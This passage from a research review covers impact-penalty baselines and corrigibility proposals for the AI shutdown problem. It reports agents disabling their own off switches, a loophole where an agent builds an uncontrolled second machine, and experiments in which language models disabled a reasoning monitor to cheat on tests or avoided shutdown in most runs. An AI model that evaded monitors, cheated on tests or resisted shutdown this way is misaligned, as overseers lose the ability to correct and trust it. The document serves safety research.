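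Lindner and colleagues conclude that a baseline should be a safe policy, which experts may have to design for each task. Krakovna and colleagues had said in 2020 that a baseline should represent what happens by default, even if that is bad, because it is meant to filter out results the agent didn't cause. A default baseline keeps the agent from meddling, while a safe one gives it something harmless to fall back on. Standing still serves both purposes on an empty pavement, but no single baseline serves both on a motorway.

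Lindner and colleagues also object that distance from a baseline ignores whether a change is good or bad. If an agent running a chemical plant is penalized for each kilogram of waste, it will choose a reaction that produces a little poison over one that produces a lot of oxygen. Adjusting the penalty per kilogram won't fix this, because the agent will shut down the plant if the penalty is high and release the poison if it is low.

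Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, add that undoing a change becomes more harmful with time, because people make plans that depend on the change. They also describe a loophole in AUP, which restrains an agent by tracking what the agent itself could achieve. The agent may be able to build a second machine outside its own control and let that machine gather the power.

### Newer work, with and without a baseline

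Some recent work still uses the older methods. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, a 2025 paper on agents that imagine how their acts affect others, considers all three baselines and chooses stepwise inaction for Turner's reasons. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses a version of AUP for agents that can't see the whole state of the world, and ranks it above the task but below deferring to humans and telling the truth. In Nayebi's one-round game, "inaction" is only a symbol in the formula for leaving the world exactly as it is, and the agent can't choose it.

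*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the penalty to language-model agents, for which nobody can calculate Q<sub>i</sub>. A group of overseers, such as smaller models, scores each act the agent proposes. The penalty is the total difference between their scores for that act and for a baseline action, such as deferring to a human. The weight, previously fixed, now changes after each step by η × (ℓ − α), where ℓ is the harm just observed, on a scale from 0 to 1, α is the average harm the user will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustments. If α is 0.05, one complete failure raises the weight as much as 19 harmless steps lower it, so the weight holds steady when one step in 20 fails completely.

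In Overman and Bayati's tests on software repairs and text-based games, the rate of violations came close to the chosen target. Their proof that the rate will be close to the target relies on a large enough weight making the agent always choose the baseline action. The proof therefore offers little protection when the baseline action is itself harmful, as it would be for the car.

Other researchers now check an AI's changes against what the user permitted, rather than comparing worlds. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 language models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task listed the changes the user had authorised, and any other change counted as collateral damage. Collateral damage occurred in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of runs that met the user's goal. The second figure includes ambiguous requests, where the model should have asked a question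 and the scoring automatically counted the goal as met. Among runs that met the goal on clear requests, the rate was 4.1%. Rates for individual models ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, though newer models have since replaced most of those tested. When the researchers made three of the models ask for confirmation, collateral damage fell by 52–71%, but task completion rates also fell, by 13 to 17 percentage points.

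A list of permissions is easier to check than a counterfactual. Three people independently reviewed a sample of changes, and in the 78 cases where they had a clear majority, it agreed with the automatic verdict 72 times. But such a list covers only what an agent does, so an agent that opened a door with permission and left it open would have no violations on record.

In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), toolmakers label each tool in advance as a pure calculation, a read, a correctable write or a destructive change. A checker then looks for destructive steps that the user never confirmed. The labels assume that reading is harmless, but *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) studies "trap reads", in which looking at something permanently removes the agent's ability to make a change it will need later. An agent facing a trap read therefore can't treat gathering information as equivalent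 to doing nothing.

### Which "nothing" do other people expect?

Suppose a hospital robot takes medicine to a ward every night. A porter who could do the job has watched it for months and has gone home because they expect it to come. Tonight the robot makes its delivery. What difference did the robot make?

| What "the robot does nothing" means | What the porter does | Does the medicine arrive? |
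|---|---|---|
| It stands still tonight | She is already at home | No |
| It has a policy of standing still, which she has foreseen | She stays and delivers it | Yes |
| The hospital never installed it | It depends on what the hospital did instead | Unclear |

The robot made all the difference to the ward compared with standing still tonight, but none compared with a policy of standing still. The porter is in the position of Newcomb's predictor, and her presence is like the million in the box. A causal decision theorist varies only tonight's act and holds her forecast fixed, whereas varying the policy changes the forecast too. People disagree about Parfit's hitchhiker over the same choice between varying the act and varying the policy.

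Inaction from the start, though it sounds like a policy, changes the porter's forecast only if the starting point is early enough. If the designer starts the baseline this evening, the porter's forecast is already part of the starting state, and the medicine doesn't arrive. If she starts it in the robot's first week, the porter sees an idle robot and never learns to rely on it.

Another baseline is a world in which the robot was never deployed. This differs from a world in which it sits idle because, as Lindner and colleagues point out, an agent's mere presence can affect its surroundings. Krakovna and colleagues trace this baseline to Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein, who conditioned on the event that nobody ever turns the system on. Conditioning on that event also brings in evidence about why nobody did. For example, a hospital that never switched on its new robot may have had a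 fire, and a designer would not want the robot to treat a burnt ward as normal. She could avoid this by letting a random device decide whether the robot starts, much as the counterfactual oracle relies on random erasures.

The two kinds of supposition differ in what would make one correct. One-boxers and two-boxers each think that theirs is the one a rational agent should use. A designer, however, can choose a baseline for its effects on the agent's behaviour, whether or not it correctly answers "what would have happened without the robot?" The stepwise baseline doesn't answer that correctly, since it treats a door the robot has just opened as though it had always been open. Turner and colleagues chose it because it stopped the agent from putting vases back. Overman and Bayati even allow the baseline to be the act on which their overseers' scores vary least.

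Even after the designer has chosen a baseline, the robot can calculate the wrong penalty. If it wrongly predicts that the porter would step in, the penalty will be wrong under any baseline that includes the porter. The designer also needs a separate way to decide which effects are good. Without one, she can't tell that closing the door is an improvement and returning the vase is a fault. Krakovna and colleagues rely on the task reward for this, and *Task Success Is Not Enough* relies on the user's authorisation.

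## What should a correctable AI suppose about its off switch?

In Turner and colleagues' grid worlds, an agent without an impact penalty disabled its own off switch. A penalty can discourage this, but other researchers have tried to remove the agent's reason for doing it. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues call an AI *corrigible* if it cooperates when its programmers try to correct it. Such an AI tolerates or helps with attempts to alter it or turn it off, and doesn't deceive or manipulate its programmers. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least to report the damage. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes itself or builds new agents.

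They study a small part of this, an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should shut down if someone presses the button, and should not try to prevent or cause a press. Any agents it builds should also obey the button. Otherwise it should pursue its normal goal.

An agent will care about the button if it has a task that it can't finish once it is off, even if it has no wish to survive. Suppose finishing is worth 10, shutting down properly after a press is worth c, and there is a 50% chance that the operators will press the button. The agent could give up 1 unit of its work to lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%.

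Leave it alone: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5c = 5 + 0.5c

Lower it: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1c = 8.1 + 0.1c

Raise it: 0.1 × 9 + 0.9c = 0.9 + 0.9c

The agent leaves the probability alone only if c is between 7.75 and 10.25. The easier it is to influence the operators, the closer c must be to 10. No fixed value of c would work for long. As Soares and colleagues point out, an agent that won the lottery would expect to achieve more by staying on, and would then have a reason to avoid shutdown.

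### A correcting term

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had suggested making an AI indifferent to such an event. Soares and colleagues adapt the idea by letting the value of shutdown adjust itself. They start with two utility functions, U<sub>N</sub> for normal operation and U<sub>S</sub> for shutdown, and combine them as follows, where a is the agent's first action:

- If nobody presses the button, U = U<sub>N</sub>
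- If somebody presses it, U = U<sub>S</sub> + f(a)

f(a) = E[U<sub>N</sub> | no press; a] − E[U<sub>S</sub> | press; a]

The first part of f compensates the agent for what it would have expected to achieve without a press. The second part cancels what it expects to get from shutting down. If p is the probability of a press after action a, the expected utility of a is

(1 − p) × E[U<sub>N</sub> | no press; a] + p × (E[U<sub>S</sub> | press; a] + f(a)) = E[U<sub>N</sub> | no press; a]

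The probability p has dropped out, so the agent won't give up any normal utility just to make a press more or less likely. After a press it still shuts down, because f depends only on its first action and can't affect how it ranks its later ones. Before a press, it behaves exactly like an agent that pursues U<sub>N</sub> and is certain that nobody will press the button. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) calls this second kind of design "ignorance", and reports Armstrong's result that it is, in a certain sense, equivalent to indifference.

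### Paying for good news

There is more than one way to suppose that nobody will press the button. Say the world is equally likely to be good or bad, and normal operation is worth 10 in a good world and 0 in a bad one. The agent has two options. Under the first, the operators press the button only if the world is bad. Under the second, they decide at random whether to press it, whatever the world is like.

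| | Conditioning on no press | Intervening to set no press |
|---|---|---|
| They press only in a bad world | 10 | 5 |
| They press at random | 5 | 5 |

Under the first option, the button stays unpressed only if the world is good, so an agent that conditions on no press expects 10. An agent that intervenes imagines the button staying unpressed whatever the world is like, so it learns nothing about the world and expects 5 under either option.

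The correcting term uses conditioning, so Soares and colleagues' agent prefers the first option and would give up almost 5 units of utility to get it. If choosing the first option loses 4 units, the agent still values it at 6, compared with 5 for the second. But neither option makes a good world more likely. The agent gives up utility to ensure that the button is pressed whenever the news is bad, because it calculates as if the button will not be pressed.

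The paper contains nearly the same example. A coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. The expected value is 5 if the agent just watches the toss, and 10 if it arranges for a button press after tails. So the agent has a reason to cause a press, which the design was meant to prevent. Soares and colleagues compare this to the old complaint that evidential decision theory recommends "managing the news". They suggest counterfactual reasoning might fix the problem, and leave the details to later work.

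The comparison is a little unfair to EDT. An ordinary evidential theorist conditions only on her own act, and arranging for a press after tails is no evidence that the coin will land heads. The trouble arises because this agent also conditions on nobody pressing the button, which happens after the act. A one-boxer could therefore reject this agent's reasoning without changing her mind about Newcomb's problem.

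A second fault would remain even if the agent intervened. The expected utility of the first action no longer depends on U<sub>S</sub>, so the agent ignores how well shutdown would go. If it is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site, it won't accept even the slightest inconvenience to make the machinery stop safely when someone presses the button, however heavily U<sub>S</sub> penalizes machinery that keeps running. Soares and colleagues think this fault is harder to fix, because it follows from requiring the agent to act exactly as U<sub>N</sub> recommends until someone presses the button.

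Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, list conditions under which utility indifference works. The main one is that an agent pursuing its normal goal already leaves the human vigilant and able to shut everything down, including any agents it has built. This is a strong assumption because it includes much of what the designer wanted to achieve.

The compensation also depends on when the agent calculates it. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers a naive version, which gives the agent the value it would expect from carrying on, calculated at the point of shutdown. This makes the agent indifferent at that point, but beforehand it may still prefer a course of action that never gets there, if that course is worth slightly more. The paper suggests basing the compensation on the value the agent would expect if it avoided shutdown altogether.

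### Interruptions that are not part of the task

Later designs replace the supposition that nobody will press the button with other suppositions. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong consider agents that learn by trial and error, such as a robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting a box in a warehouse and 1 for carrying one in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. If the robot treats these interruptions as part of the task, trying to carry in a box earns only 0.5 on average (ignoring the time spent walking), so the robot learns to stay indoors.

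Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change to the robot's behavior, imposed from outside. The robot should keep learning what is best on the assumption that nobody will interrupt it again. Some standard algorithms, such as Q-learning, already do this. Q-learning estimates the value of an action by assuming that the agent will take the best available action next. Sarsa, a similar algorithm, uses the action the agent actually takes next, even if it was forced, so the agent learns to avoid situations where people interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong correct Sarsa by replacing the forced action in this calculation with one the agent would have chosen itself.

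Their proofs require some randomness in whether an interruption takes effect, because an agent could never learn what lies beyond a place where people always stopped it. The probability of interruption can rise towards 1 as the agent learns.

An agent that assumes it won't be interrupted has no reason to prepare for an interruption. If its operators switch it off at 2 a.m. every night, they will want it to put down whatever it is carrying first. Orseau and Armstrong acknowledge this and say that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

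### A button that does nothing in the plan

In Koen Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, the agent plans in an imagined world where people may press the stop button but pressing it doesn't stop the agent. The agent finds the best action in that world and performs it in the real one, where a separate rule stops the agent if someone presses the button.

This differs from assuming that nobody presses the button. In the example with good and bad worlds, the operators may press it in the bad world, but the agent keeps working there and gets 0. The bad world stays in the average, so both options are worth 5 and the agent won't give up anything to get good news.

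Holtman handles corrections to the agent's goal in the same way. Suppose people can enter an improved reward function at a terminal. An agent that expects to be scored by whatever function is entered later has a strong reason to get one entered that gives higher scores. Holtman's agent scores every imagined future by the function it has now, so it gains nothing when the function changes.

One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would notice that the button interferes with its reward and would remove the button. Holtman answers that this confuses the agent with the planner in the imagined world. Only the planner maximizes that reward, and in its world the button doesn't interfere with it. This seems right about the direct incentive. But the imagined world also contains people, and the agent's goal may give it an indirect reason to control the button because of how those people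 would behave. Holtman accepts this, and adds that errors in the learned model or random exploration could also damage the mechanism. He concludes that designers can't reduce the risk to zero and should use several independent safety mechanisms.

Critics disagree about whether Holtman's earlier design, in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), solves the problem of successors. One argued that the agent would build successors that resist shutdown, because the shutdown goal cancels out before anyone presses the button, as it does in the design by Soares and colleagues. Another replied that the agent in the paper's simulation declines to build such successors when it has the chance. The first critic expected to find an error in the proof but had not found one.

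### Two planners with opposite assumptions

That exchange took place under *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, in which John Wentworth and David Lorell try to give the shutdown goal some influence before anyone presses the button. Their AI contains two planners:

- The first maximizes E[U<sub>N</sub> | do(button = unpressed), observations]
- The second maximizes E[U<sub>S</sub> | do(button = pressed), observations]

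Each planner can veto any action, and a veto triggers a default action, such as doing nothing. Each is certain that it is right about the button, so they agree that whichever turns out to be right will control the AI from then on. The second planner vetoes anything that would make a later shutdown go worse than the default, including the construction of agents that ignore the button. This veto addresses the problem with the heavy machinery. Neither planner sees any way to affect the button, so neither should try to, though Wentworth and Lorell say this is the claim they are least sure of.

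One reader tried to show that both planners would sometimes agree to influence the button. A simplified version of the reader's example has three equally likely cases. In one, the operators press the button, and in another, they don't. Both cases are worth 0 to each planner. In the third, the AI controls the button, which is worth 6 to the first planner and −6 to the second. What should the AI do with the button in the third case?

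| | First planner | Second planner |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning, if the AI would press | 0 | −3 |
| Conditioning, if the AI would not press | 3 | 0 |
| Intervening, whatever the AI would do | 2 | −2 |

If the planners condition on the state of the button, both prefer the AI not to press, because the first wants the third case included in its average and the second wants it left out. The reply was that the proposal uses interventions instead, and a planner that sets the button by intervention keeps all three cases in its average whatever the AI does, so it is indifferent to whether the AI presses. The reader accepted this and raised other problems.

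Where the intervention goes in the design also matters. Another comment on the proposal quotes a version of Soares and colleagues' utility function whose compensation is E[U<sub>N</sub> | do(no press)]. Suppose U<sub>S</sub> is always 0. In the example with good and bad worlds, if the operators press only in the bad world, the agent gets 10 in the good world and compensation of 5 in the bad one, which averages 7.5. If they press at random, it averages 5. The agent would still give up utility for good news, though only half as much. The incentive disappears completely only if the compensation is calculated for the world the agent is actually in, so that it gets nothing in the bad one.

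Other readers objected that both planners hold false beliefs. The planners would bet that the button is independent of whether a human presses it, and anyone who knew better could take their money. Wentworth and Lorell's side conceded that a corrigible agent may be inefficient in some ways. They suggested adding a third planner that bets using accurate beliefs, but couldn't say whether this would bring back a reason to influence the button. Another worry was that the second planner, expecting an early shutdown, would veto any investment whose losses come before its gains. The reply was that this depends on U<sub>S</sub>, which needn't count such losses in the same way.

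The proposal also inherits the weaknesses of causal decision theory. The remedy suggested in the discussion for Newcomb-like problems, borrowed from functional decision theory (FDT), is for each planner to set every simulated copy of the button as well as the real one. The designer would then have to decide which processes count as copies, and FDT's proponents have not answered that question for algorithms.

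### Futures of equal length

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes changing the agent's preferences while leaving its beliefs about the button accurate. His proposal responds to his own theorem, which *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out. Under six assumptions about an agent's preferences and foresight, the agent will reliably try to prevent a button press if it prefers what it expects without one, and will try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects after one. An exactly indifferent agent would do neither, but even the slightest change in either prospect ends that indifference.

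A *lack* of preference is more robust than exact indifference. Someone may have no preference between becoming a lawyer and a teacher, and still have none if the law firm adds $100 to the salary. If they were exactly indifferent, the extra $100 would make them choose law. Thornley wants an agent to lack preferences in this way between futures of different lengths, but to have ordinary preferences between futures of the same length.

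Cullen and colleagues trained learners towards this in 2026, in grid worlds where the learner collects coins and can press a button that changes how long the game lasts. Thorstad describes their two measures. A learner is *neutral* if it makes each possible length equally likely. Its *usefulness* is

Σ<sub>l</sub> Pr(L = l) × E[C | L = l] / (the most coins it could expect in a game of length l)

L is the length of the game and C is the number of coins collected. The learners came close to the maximum on both measures.

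Thorstad compares their reasoning to an argument for not paying taxes. Either you will go to jail or you won't, and either way you would be better off with the money, so you shouldn't pay. The student who took his exam result as given made the same mistake. Suppose a short game contains one coin and a long one contains 100. A perfectly neutral learner picks each length half the time and averages 50.5 coins, yet it gets a perfect usefulness score. A learner that cared only about coins would always choose the long game and get 100. Cullen and colleagues know that their measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense. Part of the loss in coins is deliberate, since they don't want the agent to value running for longer. But the agent would be just as neutral about lengthening its run in ways its operators would welcome.

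Another objection concerns probabilities within a single length. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* warns that an agent might leave the overall chance of a press unchanged and still use the button to improve its prospects in futures where the button isn't pressed. This happens in the example with good and bad worlds. If the random presses come half the time, a press has a 50% chance under both options. But given a long run, the first option is worth 10 and the second 5, so an agent that compares options by conditioning on each length prefers the first. Like Soares and colleagues' agent, it accepts a loss to get good news.

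### A refusal that the agent never uses

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, gives the agent a real option to refuse any correction at no cost, and then rewards it for not using that option. Each choice has two parts, a basic action a and a decision to accept or refuse corrections. In slightly simplified symbols, the agent's reward is

R<sub>C</sub> = Q(a, refuse) + δ × (1 if it accepts, 0 if it refuses)

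Q(a, refuse) is the value the agent predicts for the original goal if it takes action a and refuses corrections, and δ is a small bonus. The agent receives the reward as soon as it chooses, before it acts, and considers only the reward for its present choice.

Suppose going straight to a target is worth 10 if the agent refuses corrections, but only 5 if it accepts them, because its operators may shut it down on the way. A detour that prevents any shutdown request is worth 9. If δ is 0.5, the values are:

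| | Original goal | Hudson's version |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight, refuse | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight, accept | 5 | 10.5 |
| Take the detour, refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Take the detour, accept | 9 | 9.5 |

The agent goes straight to the target and accepts corrections. It has no reason to take the detour because it could refuse a correction without losing anything. It also has no reason to refuse, since it gets the same credit if it accepts. Hudson proves that the new goal is corrigible and does not reduce performance as long as nobody requests a correction.

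Like Holtman's planner, this agent doesn't give up value to get good news. It conditions on its own refusal to shut down, not on the operators' decision. If it refuses, it is still running in the bad world, so both options in that example are worth 5. The agent can also test its predictions about refusal, because refusing is something it can do. Hudson suggests that during training, the agent's choice to accept shutdown should take effect only some of the time, so that the agent also learns what happens when it refuses. The counterfactual oracle similarly learns from occasional erasures.

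The transformation has limits. It doesn't penalize an action that happens to prevent corrections if the agent loses nothing by taking it, so Hudson recommends ensuring that the agent loses at least a little by disrupting the correction system. A version that covers newly built agents assumes we know which actions would create incorrigible ones. The agent may also do serious damage before anyone corrects it. Hudson relies on the original goal to make shutdown safe.

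In a grid world with one authorized source of shutdown requests and one unauthorized source, the method usually produced the intended behavior. Ordinary training almost never did, even with a bonus for accepting updates or a rule that forced the agent to accept them. Hudson also tested three language models on programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating. A monitor read their reasoning and would shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When Hudson instructed the models to pass the tests and told them they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73.4% of the time. When the prompt described the transformed goal instead, they disabled it 1% of the time. They still cheated in about 92% of cases, since the new goal gave them no reason to program honestly.

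### Ranking deference above the task

Nayebi doesn't ask the agent to suppose anything false about the button. His agent scores each action separately for deference, preserving access to the switch, truthfulness, caution and usefulness, and adds the scores with weights α<sub>1</sub> to α<sub>5</sub>. In the one-round version, it can wait for a human's decision, act at once, or switch itself off. Waiting scores +1 for deference, and the other two score −1. So waiting gains 2α<sub>1</sub>, while the most it could lose on truthfulness, caution and usefulness is

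2α<sub>3</sub> + α<sub>4</sub> + 2Bα<sub>5</sub>

B is a limit on how good or bad the task's result can be. Nayebi makes α<sub>1</sub> large enough that waiting always scores highest, even if the human is poorly informed or makes mistakes. The proof is simple because the designer has rewarded deference directly. The hard part is recognising what counts as waiting, or as preserving the switch, in a complicated world. For tasks with many steps, Nayebi proves a limit on the probability of a violation if the agent has learned the scores accurately enough and plans nearly optimally. He also proves that an agent can be corrigible without being beneficial. To guarantee a benefit, he has to assume that the human switches the agent off whenever its action would be worse than shutdown.

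Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon argued in December 2025 that designers need a gap in utility "infinitely larger" than the utilities of the agent's tasks to rule out its evading shutdown. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on the law and governance of AI agents, notes that their solution works only if the surrounding systems can cope when the agent stops. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, proposes giving an AI the primary goal of being turned off, in the hope that a system capable enough to defeat its safeguards would use that ability to shut down. This abandons Soares and colleagues' requirement that an agent should not try to get its shutdown button pressed. They had warned that an agent that wanted to be shut down, but couldn't do it alone, might behave badly so that people would shut it down.

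### When a press carries information

Operators usually have a reason for pressing the button, and an agent that models the press as an intervention ignores that reason when it plans. In the *off-switch game* of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the agent treats the press as evidence about whether its plan is good. Suppose the agent wants whatever its user wants, and thinks its plan is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10 to her. Acting at once has an expected value of 0. If she knows the plan's value and can switch the agent off, waiting for her decision has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. The agent keeps the switch because it expects to learn from her decision.

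This reason disappears if the agent is sure of its goal or thinks the user chooses badly. *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds the original paper's condition that the agent must have no other source for the same information. The agent must also already be trying to do what the user wants. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that instead aims to maximize people's inner satisfaction and is unsure what produces it. It would study whether stimulants or opiates work better, but would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people by switching it off.

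Thornstad thinks theorems like Thornley's leave out how a request can change what an agent prefers. His dog prefers eating something disgusting to leaving it alone, but drops it when told to. An AI might likewise prefer to keep running but prefer to stop once someone asks, either because the request is evidence of danger or because the AI cares about respecting it. He argues that anyone who expects an AI to cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning has to assume the AI is badly mistaken about what people want or largely indifferent to it. Those assumptions may be true, but Thornley's theorem doesn't establish them.

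In an experiment Thorstad discusses, Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models a list of mathematics problems and told them partway through that requesting the next one would shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88–95% of runs. After an instruction to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In a follow-up at Google DeepMind, telling three leading models exactly how to comply reduced the rate of shutdown avoidance to zero, as did giving the reason for the shutdown, which was that a more capable system would replace them. These results fit Thorstad's account, since the models seem to have treated a vague announcement as an obstacle to their task and a clear request as part of it. But no model in the experiment had much to lose by stopping, and Thorstad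 warns against drawing broad conclusions from a single task.
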